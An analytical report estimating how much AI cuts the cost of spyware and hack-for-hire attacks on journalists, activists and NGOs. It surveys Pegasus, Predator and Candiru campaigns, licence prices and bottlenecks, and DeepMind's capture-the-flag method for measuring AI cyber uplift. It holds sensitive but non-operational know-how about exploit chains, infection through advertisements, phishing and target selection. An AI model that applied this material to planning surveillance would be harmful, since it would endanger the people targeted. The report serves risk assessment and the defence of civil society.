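# Estimating how far AI makes hacking of journalists, activists and NGOs cheaper

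## Mercenary spyware, its targets and the idea of uplift

Mercenary spyware is phone-surveillance software that private firms develop and sell to governments. The best-known products are Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group; Predator, from a shifting alliance of companies that trades as Intellexa; and Graphite, from Paragon Solutions, also Israeli. The firms say their tools serve police work and counterterrorism, but governments have also repeatedly used them against journalists, activists, lawyers, opposition figures and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Hacking someone's phone this way takes money, scarce technical skill and much patient human work, and AI systems can now do some of that work. How much cheaper this makes an operation depends on which parts were expensive before, and for whom.

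### Makers, buyers and targets

Google tracks about 40 spyware vendors, according to its report *Buying Spying* (2024). Many operate openly, with websites, sales teams and appearances at conferences. They rely on individual researchers who find flaws in software, and on brokers who buy and resell those flaws. The vendor builds the flaws into a product that a police force or intelligence agency can use without hacking expertise. The government customer then picks the target, prepares the campaign that delivers the spyware and monitors the data it sends back.

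*Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) lists 561 entities in 46 countries that took part in the spyware market between 1992 and 2024, with clusters in Israel, India and Italy. The count includes investors, suppliers, holding companies and named individuals, so it is a poor guide to how many firms can break into a phone. Graham and colleagues treat the list as a sample and think it almost certainly undercounts brokers and resellers. They found ten such intermediaries in Mexico alone, some of which appear to have drawn up misleading contracts that hid both the product and NSO Group's part in the sale.

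The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* study of intermediaries (March 2026) explains that many states buy spyware because they lack the staff to build it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) estimates that around 100 countries have bought commercial intrusion software, up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). Not all of these countries have bought Pegasus-class phone spyware, and even fewer are publicly known to have abused it.

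Apple tells its customers that the vast majority of them will never be targeted by mercenary spyware, and that the people who are targeted are often journalists, activists, politicians and diplomats. According to Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026), an attacker with Pegasus on a phone can do whatever the owner can do, and can also switch on the microphone and camera unnoticed. Encrypted messaging offers no protection, because encryption guards a message on its way between two phones, while the spyware reads it on the phone itself. Intellexa's marketing material for Predator also lists access to emails, stored passwords, call logs, contacts and location.

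A count of infected phones understates the number of people an operation exposes, because much of the material on a phone belongs to other people. Pegasus infected the phones of Carlos Dada, who runs the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro, and 21 colleagues, in one case for 269 days. Dada told Google, "We lost all our sources the day we published," referring to El Faro's disclosure of the infections.

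### Three kinds of operation

Licensed spyware is the most sophisticated and most expensive way to get at an activist's data. Hack-for-hire groups are contractors that break into accounts or devices for clients, who need not be governments. They usually rely on deception and cheaper tools, and a typical job is to trick someone into giving up their email password. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, covers both this sort of phishing and zero-click spyware in its account of the field, *Targeted Surveillance*.

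Police can also take a phone and copy its contents with extraction tools, which are sold as forensic equipment. The Citizen Lab's *Counterintelligence for civil society* describes a multi-year investigation, published in January 2026, which found that Jordan's security services had used Cellebrite products on civil society members' devices. Extraction requires no deception or remote attack, but the state must first get hold of the phone through an arrest, a border check or a raid. It therefore works only where the state can reach the person, and the owner usually knows that the phone was taken.

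Some state operations fit none of these descriptions neatly. NCSC's *UK and allies expose spyware used by Iranian state actors* describes state operatives targeting, again, dissidents, activists and journalists.

### The attack chain

All of these operations follow an attack chain of five steps: choosing a target, obtaining a way in, delivering it, running the spyware (or reading the account) and using the data. Google also divides an infection into five steps, but its list covers only the technical stages, from delivery to the moment the phone sends data back. It leaves out the work at either end, where people decide whom to watch and interpret what they collect. Much of that work consists of reading and writing, which language models do well.

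| Step | Licensed spyware | Hack-for-hire | Seized phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Government customer | Client | Police or security service |
| Obtaining a way in | Vendor, with exploits it builds or buys | Contractor, usually by deception | Maker of the extraction tool |
| Delivering it | Customer, with the vendor's systems | Contractor | Officer holding the phone |
| Running it | Customer, with vendor support | Contractor | Officer, who copies the contents |
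| Using the data | Government customer | Client | Police or security service |

To target someone, the operator needs at least a phone number and often the type of device. One of Intellexa's partner firms specialised in finding such details in open sources.

Getting into the phone is the step that has made the industry notorious. Attackers look for a flaw in the phone's software and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not know about and has not fixed, so an exploit for it works even on a fully updated phone. One exploit is rarely enough, because phones confine each app to a sandbox, a compartment from which it cannot read other apps' data. The attacker has to get code running on the phone, break out of the sandbox, and then gain full control of the system. The sequence of exploits that does this is called an exploit chain, and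 according to Google it often contains three or four different zero-days. Chains for current phones sell for millions of euros, and they do not last, because fixing one flaw can disable the whole chain. NSO Group reportedly kept several exploits and rotated them as phone companies issued fixes, according to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* (May 2026).

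Spyware is usually delivered either through a one-click infection, which requires the target to open a link, or a zero-click infection, which requires no action by the target. Santiago Aguirre, director of the Mexican human rights organisation Centro Prodh, has experienced both. In 2017 he found two messages on his phone that had been carefully tailored to seem plausible to him, each with a link that installed Pegasus. In 2022 Pegasus infected his phone again without any action on his part. The two methods differ in price, and one-click attacks also involve more labour and risk for the attacker. Someone has to write a message convincing enough to make the target tap the link, and a suspicious recipient can pass the link to an investigator as evidence.

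"Zero-click" is also an industry marketing term, as Amnesty International's *Predator Files* (2023) points out, and it covers more than remote attacks through a messaging app. An attacker who controls the mobile network, or is physically near the target, can sometimes trigger a one-click exploit without the target's help. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) found that Predator relied almost entirely on one-click exploits, and that Intellexa had built several delivery systems so that its customers would not need the target to click. Delivery has also become a separate business. The Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (October 2026) identified an Israeli company, Discover-Tech, that helped several spyware firms infect phones through online advertisements, and found infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. A state can therefore buy a delivery method that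 needs no persuasive message, which limits how much it would gain from an AI model that writes such messages.

Once the spyware is running, it sends data to a system on the customer's premises through a series of relay servers that hide the customer's identity. The licence limits the number of infections. A leaked 2022 offer for Predator allowed the customer to monitor ten phones at once and make 100 successful infections in total, all inside the customer's own country. Vendor staff sometimes have access to these systems too. A leaked training video from 2023 shows Intellexa staff connecting to a live customer system and suggests that they could reach at least ten such systems.

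The last step, using the data, is the least visible. Someone has to listen to the recordings, read the messages and decide what is useful. The results occasionally become public. Aguirre learned that someone had intercepted his calls when he heard his own voice on the radio. An unknown person had edited the recordings to make him seem an ally of a drug cartel.

### How cases come to light

Spyware vendors and their customers do not announce whom they have hacked, so the public record depends on a few sources. Many recent investigations begin with a warning from a phone maker. Since 2021 Apple has alerted users in more than 150 countries when it has detected signs of a mercenary spyware attack. It calls these high-confidence alerts but does not disclose what triggers them or name the attacker. The digital rights group Access Now, whose helpline Apple recommends, says an alert does not show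 whether the attack succeeded.

Finding that out takes forensic work, mostly by the Citizen Lab, Amnesty International's Security Lab and Access Now, often with a local partner. Investigators search system files, logs and process histories for traces of known spyware, match the dates to events in the person's life, and may ask a peer organisation to check the result. In Serbia, members of the student protest movement went to the SHARE Foundation, a local digital rights group, after receiving warnings from Apple. The Citizen Lab then examined one activist's iPhone and confirmed a Pegasus infection from December 2025 and January 2026. By October, the Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported that at least 14 people had been targeted in the country that year. Amnesty International also publishes the technical traces it finds so other groups can look for them on more phones.

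Leaks and court cases reveal details about spyware vendors and their customers that examining victims' phones cannot. Journalists obtained internal Intellexa documents and videos, which Amnesty International helped to authenticate. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to the company, including its founder, Tal Dilian, who denies any crime. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) recounts that it took the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, a Predator target, almost five years to get that far. At the trial a former Intellexa engineer testified to pitching Predator to state agencies in countries including Colombia, Kenya, Mongolia and the United Kingdom, Common Dreams reported. The pitches don't show that these agencies bought Predator, but few other sources reveal even that much about the customers.

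This record is partial, and some cases are more likely to be missing than others. Zero-click attacks leave fewer traces than one-click attacks, which leave links behind, and Access Now warns that a clean result does not prove a phone is safe. The record also misses people who receive no alert or have nobody to send a phone to. Changes in the number of reported cases are hard to interpret too. After a 2026 round of Apple alerts to users in 110 countries, Access Now heard from 30 to 40 percent more people than usual. But Apple had just begun to show its alerts on the lock screen, which Gizmodo's *Apple Is Sending Out a Huge Wave of Spyware Warnings* suggests as one reason for the rise. A jump in reported cases would therefore be weak evidence on its own that AI had increased the number of attacks.

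### Baseline, uplift and bottleneck

Suppose a bakery can mix dough for 100 loaves an hour, but its oven holds only 40, so its baseline output is 40 loaves an hour. A faster mixer may save some wages, but it adds no bread because the oven is the bottleneck. A second oven doubles the output to 80.

The baseline is what attackers achieve, and at what cost, without meaningful help from AI. Uplift is how much AI changes their success, speed, costs or number of targets from that baseline. The bottleneck is the step whose cost or difficulty limits the whole operation. If a spyware customer's licence covers ten phones at a time, an AI model that writes convincing messages might get more targets to open a link and save the staff some hours, but the customer could still watch only ten phones at once.

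The baseline for measuring AI's uplift also changes. In 2023, Amnesty International expected the cost of each infection to rise every year as phones became harder to attack. If so, a vendor whose costs hold steady may be getting substantial help from AI, which a comparison with last year's prices would not show.

### Four attackers, four answers

A spyware vendor's main expenses are finding flaws and keeping exploit chains working. The Atlantic Council argues that AI will make zero-days much cheaper and quicker to find, and that sanctions will be less likely to put vendors out of business if they have lower costs to recoup. Its main evidence is Google's May 2026 report of the first known case of hackers using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day. That flaw would have let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the second check at login, which falls short of the exploit chain needed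 to take over a phone. AI does seem likely to lower vendors' costs, but it is unclear by how much, and vendors may not lower their prices in response.

A government that buys mercenary spyware already has a way to break into phones. AI could help it pick targets, write messages and, above all, review the recordings and chats it collects, but the licence still caps how many phones it can monitor. Review may currently be limited by the number of analysts who speak the right language.

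Unlike spyware vendors, hack-for-hire groups have no caps on targets and no exploit chains. Their work is mostly deception, so cheaper and better deception should almost directly increase the number of people they can attack. They could plausibly get uplift from AI sooner than vendors do, even though each break-in yields less.

Uplift is hardest to estimate for newcomers, such as start-up vendors, criminal groups, or states that used to buy spyware and now want to build their own. The Atlantic Council expects AI to lower the cost of entry for all of them, and cites iPhone exploit kits that have already reached criminal groups. The kits are evidence that finished tools spread, but not that AI helped anyone make or use them. Newcomers can also hire help. Resellers already bundle exploits with training and technical support, and some intermediaries assist with the hands-on work of an operation.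 The baseline for a newcomer with money is therefore what it could buy from these suppliers, and AI provides uplift only to the extent that it is cheaper, better or easier to get. For a newcomer with no money or contacts, the baseline is close to zero, so even modest help could make a large difference.

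## What documented campaigns looked like and what they cost

Investigators usually confirm between a handful and a few dozen targets per campaign against civil society. The operations range from spyware licences worth millions of euros to a police officer with a confiscated phone. Five recent campaigns, one lawsuit and a few price offers give a rough baseline.

### Infection by advertisement at Al Jazeera

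In 2024, the technology team at the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera noticed unusual patterns on devices used by some of its journalists. The patterns continued into 2025, and the network asked the Citizen Lab to investigate. The investigators traced the activity to online advertisements. This account comes from an Al Jazeera article that also appears in the Dominican Republic Post as *Israeli ad-tech firm helped spy on Al Jazeera devices* (2026).

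Discover-Tech, the Israeli company that bought the advertisements, had presented itself as an ordinary advertising business. Advertising space on websites and in apps is sold in automated auctions, which give bidders enough information about the viewer to target a single person. Discover-Tech combined this targeting with advertisements carrying code that could infect the chosen person's device as soon as the advertisement appeared on the screen. The spyware came from Candiru, an Israeli vendor that the US government blacklisted in 2021 and that now operates as Integrity Labs.

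Network logs from Al Jazeera show devices repeatedly contacting Discover-Tech's servers and then Candiru's. From an infected Windows computer, investigators also recovered a file containing server addresses that matched Candiru's. The Citizen Lab attributes the attack to Candiru with high confidence. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*, separates this direct evidence from the lab's inferences, such as its view that Discover-Tech's main purpose was to serve spyware firms.

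Accounts conflict on how many victims were infected and how many were only targeted. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026) refers to the targeting of at least 45 Al Jazeera devices. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, reports infected devices belonging to at least 45 journalists, and Rijo also writes that 45 devices received the spyware. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) says that 45 is the number of devices targeted, not a count of confirmed infections. It seems safer to conclude that Candiru's customer targeted at least 45 devices and infected an unknown share of them, because a log can show that a device contacted an attack server without showing that the infection worked.

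Discover-Tech's reach was far larger. In four months of 2026, it bid on 3.77 billion chances to show an ad, across almost 200,000 apps and websites. Its ads also made millions of devices contact Candiru's servers, probably for tracking and reconnaissance. Most people who saw one received no attack code. Confiant, an advertising security firm that ran a parallel investigation, could tie only a tiny fraction of the ads to Candiru, according to Reuters' *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say* (2026).

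Conventional software had therefore already made it cheap to profile millions of people. Other victims may exist whose employers never collected the logs that would reveal them. Even so, finding people and reaching their screens does not seem to be the bottleneck in this operation.

### The 2026 wave in Serbia

Attackers targeted at least 14 people in Serbia in 2026, including activists, opposition party members and members of the student-led protest movement. The SHARE Foundation, which led the investigation with support from the Citizen Lab and Amnesty International, noted that the attacks coincided with the run-up to local elections on 29 March. CyberScoop reported that the foundation called the attacks the biggest wave of spyware surveillance in Serbia.

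In October the Citizen Lab named two more people, but only one case is a confirmed infection. It found with high confidence that someone had hacked Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students, with Pegasus that year. The other person, Rade Bajić, had investigated corruption in a failed construction project as a prosecutor, and received a threat notification from Apple. Campaign totals often mix confirmed infections with alerts, so "at least 14 people targeted" could mean 14 compromised phones or considerably fewer.

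The wave was small by the standards of mass surveillance, and its targets were chosen deliberately. A rector, a prosecutor and party members hold the contacts and plans of many other people. Someone had to know Serbian politics well enough to pick them and to time the wave for the weeks before an election.

### Predator and the Intellexa leaks

In the summer of 2025, a human rights lawyer in Pakistan's Balochistan province received a malicious link over WhatsApp from an unknown number. Amnesty International attributed the link to Predator spyware based on how the server behind it behaved and its resemblance to earlier Predator links. That single message was the first reported evidence of Predator in Pakistan.

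Amnesty published its analysis in December 2025 alongside the Intellexa Leaks, a joint investigation by the news outlets Inside Story and Haaretz and the WAV Research Collective. The leaked files helped confirm that Predator was the spyware used in abuse cases that researchers had previously found in Greece and Egypt. Around the same time, Google warned the owners of several hundred accounts in countries including Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Angola and Saudi Arabia that they were likely Predator targets.

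The leaks also give a rare indication of how many customers a spyware vendor has. Intellexa bought seven licences for remote-support software in June 2021, and Amnesty's mapping of Predator's servers around that September found seven likely customers. The training video from mid-2023 shows at least ten customers. If ten customers had each bought the package in the leaked 2022 offer, they could together have monitored 100 phones at a time and made 1,000 infections over the life of their licences. Google's several hundred warnings are of roughly the same order of magnitude. The comparison is loose, because a warning can follow a failed attempt and customers surely had different terms, but it suggests that one of the best-known spyware vendors was hacking hundreds of people, not tens of thousands.

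### Hack-for-hire in the Middle East and North Africa

In April 2026 Access Now's *Espionage for repression* exposed a campaign against two Egyptian journalists and government critics, Mostafa Al-A'sar and Ahmed Eltantawy. The attackers posed as real people and services and sent the two men to fake login pages. The Hacker News (2026) reported that these pages asked for passwords and two-factor codes, and that the attacks took place in October 2023 and January 2024. Both men had been political prisoners, and one had previously been targeted with spyware.

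Access Now examined the attacks on the two Egyptians, and SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, found that a Lebanese journalist had been targeted in 2025, probably by the same group. Lookout, a mobile security company, connected the campaign to Android spyware disguised as messaging apps and to Bitter, a South Asian espionage group better known for targeting governments and energy firms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Middle East Hack-for-Hire Operation Traced to South Asian Cyber Espionage Group*. SC Media lists targets in Egypt, Lebanon, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and possibly in Saudi Arabia, Britain and the United States.

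The client remains unknown. Access Now says it cannot confidently name a government, although at least one of the attacks appears to have originated in Egypt. The number of people affected is also unclear. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Egyptian, Lebanese journalists targeted in cyber attacks* (2026) mentions three, surely a small fraction of the total, since the campaign ran for two years in at least four countries.

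The attackers' persistence and knowledge of their targets impressed Mohammed Al-Maskati, the director of Access Now's helpline. Both take hours of human work. Marwa Fatafta, also of Access Now, says this kind of phishing is often a cheaper alternative to spyware, or a complement to it, but gives no figure. If the main expense is the time someone spends researching a journalist and writing to him repeatedly, an AI model could have saved a larger share of the cost in this campaign than in the others.

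### Seized phones in Jordan

Between January 2024 and June 2025, the Citizen Lab examined three iPhones and an Android phone that the Jordanian authorities had taken from activists and later returned. It found traces of Cellebrite's extraction tools on all four. It found three more cases in court records, which include police technical reports describing the extraction. *From Protest to Peril*, the lab's report, presents these seven cases, which arose during protests in support of Palestinians in Gaza. The lab knows of dozens more, and its older forensic records suggest that Jordan has used Cellebrite products since at least 2020.

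Jordan's intelligence service kept one activist's phone for 35 days and connected it to a Cellebrite tool after a week. When a student organiser refused to give up a passcode, officers unlocked the phone by holding it up to the student's face. In another case, police took screenshots by hand from a human rights defender's phone and said these already gave them enough evidence for an indictment. The defender received a fine of about $7,000 for posts on X.

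The Citizen Lab and its partners have identified 39 cases of remote targeting with Pegasus in Jordan between 2019 and 2023. In Serbia, Amnesty found in 2024 that the authorities had unlocked phones with Cellebrite and then installed spyware on them, which gave them continuing access without a remote exploit. A government that can arrest its critics therefore has a cheap substitute for remote hacking, so AI would help it less against critics at home than against exiles such as Al-A'sar.

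### What the WhatsApp lawsuit revealed

In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO Group for using its service to deliver Pegasus. One list in the court record contains 1,223 people in 51 countries, 456 of them in Mexico. The attacks on them all came through WhatsApp, over about two months in the spring of 2019.

That is more than 30 times the number of Pegasus cases that investigators have published for Jordan over several years. Part of the difference is geographic, since the list covers many customers. But WhatsApp could also see attacks as they passed through its servers, whereas forensic groups have to find phones one at a time. WhatsApp later detected attacks by Paragon's customers too, and notified more than 90 people it believed they had targeted, some of them civil society members in Italy, according to the Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025). Platform counts and forensic counts should therefore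 not go into the same trend line.

Most people on WhatsApp's list were not known members of civil society. The Citizen Lab, which helped WhatsApp identify victims, found more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists among the targets of the 2019 attacks, or roughly one in twelve. The true share could be higher because researchers could not identify everyone. Attacks on civil society still appear to be a minority of what customers did with Pegasus, so a customer could increase them substantially by choosing different targets, without buying anything new.

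The case also produced evidence on how much work the customer did. NSO had long maintained that its customers operate Pegasus and that it does not know whom they target. WhatsApp's lawyers, drawing on NSO's own documents and testimony, said an officer only had to enter a phone number and press a button to install the spyware, and NSO's system did the rest. Both descriptions can be largely true, because the customer could choose the target while NSO's system carried out the attack. But if the lawyers were right, customers in 2019 had almost no labour left to save on delivering the spyware, and their remaining work was choosing phone numbers and reading the data that came back.

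### Prices

Few prices for this kind of spyware are public. According to testimony in the WhatsApp case, NSO's standard price for European customers between 2018 and 2020 was $7 million for 15 devices at a time, plus $1 million to $2 million for targets abroad. The price in the leaked 2022 offer for Predator was €8 million. The New York Times has published another Intellexa proposal, in which the company offered Ukraine a larger package for €13.6 million in 2021.

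| | NSO, Europe, 2018–2020 | Intellexa, 2021 | Intellexa, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $7 million | €13.6 million | €8 million |
| Concurrent infections | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Infections in total | No public figure | 400 | 100 |
| Price per slot | About $467,000 | €680,000 | €800,000 |
| Price per infection | Cannot be calculated | €34,000 | €80,000 |

A slot is one of the concurrent infections a licence allows. The surcharge for foreign targets raises NSO's price to between $533,000 and $600,000 per slot. Customers are probably paying the surcharge more for permission to hack foreign phones than for technology, because an exploit that works on a phone in their own country generally works on the same model abroad.

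The larger of Intellexa's two offers costs €5.6 million more and includes ten more slots and 300 more infections, or less than €19,000 for each additional infection. The offers went out at different times, perhaps to customers with different bargaining power, so the difference may not be purely a bulk discount. But the drop from €80,000 per infection in the smaller offer to €34,000 in the larger one is hard to explain if each infection cost the vendor anything close to what it charged.

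### Slots, people and costs

A customer can move a slot from one phone to another, so the price per slot is not the price of spying on one person. Under Intellexa's 2022 terms, each slot could host ten infections on average. If the licence lasted a year, that would allow a little over five weeks of monitoring per infection. Customers can watch someone for longer, but that leaves less time for other targets. The longest infection at El Faro lasted 269 days, which would have occupied a slot for almost three quarters of the year.

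One target can require several infections, because spyware can disappear from a phone, for instance after a restart. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reported that attackers reinfected some phones in Jordan up to nine times. If each infection had counted towards Intellexa's limit of 100, nine infections of one person would have used €720,000 worth of the licence. At four infections per target, the licence would cover 25 people at €320,000 each.

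NSO's standard European licence could have covered all 14 people in SHARE's count for Serbia at the same time. A government could therefore carry out a country's biggest known wave of spyware attacks with one ordinary contract and no help from AI, though this does not show what the customer in Serbia bought or paid.

The price is also a poor guide to what an attack costs the vendor. Once a vendor has a working exploit chain, infecting another phone costs very little, though it risks exposing the chain. Most of the expense comes earlier, in research and development. NSO executives testified that the company spent about $52 million on this in 2023 and $59 million in 2024. At the old European price, NSO would have to sell more than eight licences a year to cover the 2024 figure. If AI halved that figure, NSO would save around $30 million a year, roughly the price of four licences.

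Smaller vendors can survive on very few contracts. Candiru grew from 12 employees in 2015 to 70 by 2018, when its revenue was $20 million to $30 million, according to court filings cited by Recorded Future (2025). Three or four sales at NSO's standard price would have brought in that much. A newcomer with cheaper research could stay in business with a small share of the market.

The licence price excludes the salaries of the customer's staff who select targets and analyse the results. Some of Predator's delivery systems also require the cooperation of a mobile operator or internet provider. A government can often get this cooperation without paying much, but a private attacker usually cannot get it at all.

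### What kept campaigns few

A shortage of working exploits probably limited licensed spyware more than anything else did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* reports that Google has linked Intellexa to at least 15 of the roughly 70 zero-days its researchers have found since 2021. At three or four zero-days per chain, that would make four or five complete chains, or about one a year. Intellexa may have had others that nobody caught, and may have reused parts of one chain in the next, but even a leading vendor seems to have had few to spare.

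A vendor's customers also share its exploits, so one careless customer can get an exploit discovered and blocked for all of them. When WhatsApp found and blocked Paragon's zero-click exploit, every customer who relied on it presumably lost it on the same day. The more people the customers attack, the sooner this is likely to happen. Licence caps therefore make sense for the vendor even if additional infections are nearly free, because they help keep its exploits working for longer and let it charge more for heavier use. Exploit kits such as Coruna and DarkSword weaken this rationing because they have spread beyond any one vendor's control.

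If this is right, cheaper exploits could lead vendors to loosen the limits in their licences. A vendor that can replace a lost exploit chain in weeks has less reason to limit its customers to ten phones. Looser limits would matter more to activists than lower prices, because a government that already has a licence could then use it on many more people.

Staff have been a constraint too, though there is less evidence for this. Candiru had 70 employees when it was selling to governments on several continents, and the industry draws on a fairly small circle of people. One of Discover-Tech's directors had earlier co-founded surveillance firms close to NSO and Intellexa, and a company linked to the manager of Intellexa's corporate network held shares in Discover-Tech. Hack-for-hire groups depend less on exploit specialists. Their limit is more likely to be the number of people who can study a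 target and keep up a deception, often in a foreign language.

Export rules and sanctions seem to have had less effect. Israel requires its spyware firms to get government permission to sell abroad, and the United States has blacklisted Candiru and NSO and imposed sanctions on Intellexa. These measures have surely cost the companies some business. Yet Amnesty found Intellexa's Predator spyware in use in Pakistan after the sanctions, and SMEX (2025) traced NSO through at least five layers of holding companies, which make ownership hard to follow. SMEX also cites a finding by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that more than a third of all countries bought spyware or similar technology between 2011 and 2023. Tools for extracting data from seized phones are even harder to control after the sale. Cellebrite stopped selling to Russia, but its main features work offline, and a year later the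 Russian authorities were boasting that they still used them.

Fear of exposure probably restrains vendors more than it restrains governments. In October 2026, Google and IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, removed Discover-Tech from their approved vendor lists after almost six years, so the company lost much of the access it was selling. A US jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million in 2025, but the judge later cut that to about $4 million. Governments have had less to lose. Researchers first reported Pegasus attacks on Jordanian activists in 2022, and more infections followed in 2023. Exposure of Cellebrite's use in Serbia in 2024 did not prevent the Pegasus attacks of 2026.

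These limits usually operated together, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. For estimating AI's effect, it matters whether a limit consists of skilled work or is something that someone imposes. An AI model could plausibly reduce the work of finding exploits or researching a journalist, but it has no direct effect on an export licence or on a government's willingness to take the political risk.

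### Gaps in the baseline

All of these counts leave out undetected attacks, which could be numerous. The Pegasus campaign in Jordan began in 2019 or earlier, but nobody noticed it until March 2021, according to OCCRP. Al Jazeera found the attacks on its journalists because it had a technology team monitoring its network, which a freelance reporter or a three-person NGO doesn't have.

No single source of detection catches every case. The Citizen Lab describes a person in Italy who worked closely with confirmed Paragon targets and received a warning from Apple but none from WhatsApp.

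Published cases over-represent people who seek help. Members of established groups in capital cities are more likely than rural organisers or activists in hiding to know an organisation that can check a phone, and to trust it with the contents. Even after a confirmed attack, victims may keep the details private out of fear. All four Jordanians whose phones the Citizen Lab examined asked to remain anonymous. The published cases are therefore weak evidence of whom attackers target most often, though they are good evidence of what attackers can do.

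The lack of data on failed attempts makes uplift especially hard to measure. Intellexa's training video shows one failed attempt, against a target in Kazakhstan, but no public figure exists for how many attempts Predator's customers make per success. Suppose that one link in 20 leads to an infection today and that better messages raise this to one in 10. The attackers' success rate would double, but researchers could not detect this from the published record, which contains a few of the successes and hardly any of the failures.

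Published cases also lag behind the attacks. The attacks on the Egyptian journalists began in October 2023 and became public in April 2026. Al Jazeera first saw signs of an attack in 2024, and the Citizen Lab published its findings in October 2026. With delays of two years or more, an AI-driven increase that began in early 2026 might not appear in published cases until 2028.

The prices are even older. The newest of the three is from 2022, and NSO's is from 2018–2020. Amnesty thinks zero-click attacks have since become more expensive, which suggests that current prices are higher, at least for the most capable products. The Intellexa figures are asking prices, which a customer may have negotiated down or rejected. There is no comparable public price for the hack-for-hire campaign, where a saving on labour would matter most.

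The attackers in the most recent campaigns may have used AI. Capable language models were widely available by the time of the first phishing attacks on Al-A'sar and Eltantawy, and an attacker in 2026 could have used much better ones. A polished message doesn't prove that a model wrote it, and investigators seldom see how attackers prepared. The 2019 attacks through WhatsApp are a safer pre-AI baseline, but phones and their defences have changed a great deal since then.

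## How AI capability is turned into an estimate of uplift

An AI model's score on hacking exercises, such as 40 solved out of 50, is not enough to estimate how many more journalists a government or a hack-for-hire group could spy on with the model's help. The estimate also depends on which steps of a real operation the exercises resemble, how much those steps cost without AI, and what the attacker would do with the savings.

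Google DeepMind, the non-profit SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have each published a method for estimating uplift from AI capability. They designed these methods for attacks on companies, governments and infrastructure, so only parts of them apply to attacks on civil society.

### Pricing each step of an attack

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main risk from AI in hacking is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for steps that used to take a lot of it. The DeepMind team proposes to track this in the way that statisticians track inflation by repeatedly pricing the same basket of goods. The researchers assemble a basket of typical attacks and assess how far AI reduces the time, money or skill that each part requires.

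To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with detailed records of past breaches. They settled on seven types of attack:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a service with traffic until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's database
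- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks

The data on the 12,000 attempts come from Google's threat intelligence staff. Most of the attempts seem to be by government-linked groups using Google's own model, Gemini. A hack-for-hire group that used another company's model, or ran an open one on its own computers, would probably be missing from the data.

The researchers next looked for bottlenecks. They divided attacks into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions inside the target's systems. Ten security experts at Google then studied 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each phase, they estimated how many working days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI, and any other costs. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and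 called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of the total cost.

Weaponisation, or preparing the malicious tools, took 36 percent of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks. Reconnaissance took 19 percent and delivery 8 percent. With so few cases, a single attack can distort the averages. For example, including SolarWinds raises the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000.

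After the researchers found the expensive phases, they looked for tests of whether AI can do them. An ideal test would measure how much time AI saves, how often it succeeds, how much skill the user still needs and how easily the work can be repeated on many targets. In practice, they used 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from the security company Pattern Labs, in which the model proves success by retrieving a hidden string.

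Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hardest. The model is long out of date, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. Its success rate was 40 percent at avoiding detection and 6 percent at exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI evaluations had neglected evasion and other phases of an attack besides exploitation.

The last stage is meant to produce a "cost differential score", which would express how much a model reduces the cost of each type of attack. The published results don't include this score, only solve rates and a colour-coded chart of potential savings. Solve rates alone don't show how much an attacker would save. A model that solves 40 percent of the challenges in some phase might save an attacker far more than 40 percent of the work if failed attempts take little effort and are easy to spot, or almost nothing if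 the attacker has to check everything by hand.

### Why the cost shares matter

In an invented example, an operation costs €1 million, including €100,000 for writing messages to the target and €600,000 for finding a way into the phone. An AI model makes one of these two steps ten times cheaper.

| Invented costs | Without AI | Messages ten times cheaper | Way in ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
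| Writing messages | €100,000 | €10,000 | €100,000 |
| Finding a way in | €600,000 | €600,000 | €60,000 |
| Everything else | €300,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Total | €1,000,000 | €910,000 | €460,000 |
| Saving | | 9% | 54% |

The same tenfold improvement is worth six times as much on the larger step. In general, if a step makes up a share *s* of the total and AI makes it *k* times cheaper, the total falls by:

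*s* × (1 − 1/*k*)

The saving can never exceed *s*, however large *k* becomes. A model that wrote the messages for free would save this attacker only 10 percent, while one that halved the cost of finding a way in would save 30 percent.

A test score therefore means little until we know the attacker's cost shares. A model that is very good at writing persuasive messages but mediocre at finding flaws would barely help the attacker in the example. The same model could greatly reduce costs for a hack-for-hire group that spends 60 percent of its money on deception.

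The shares also change as AI improves. Once finding a way in costs only €60,000, message writing accounts for 22 percent of the remaining cost, up from 10 percent. Evaluators may then have reason to consider a result they could reasonably have ignored a year earlier.

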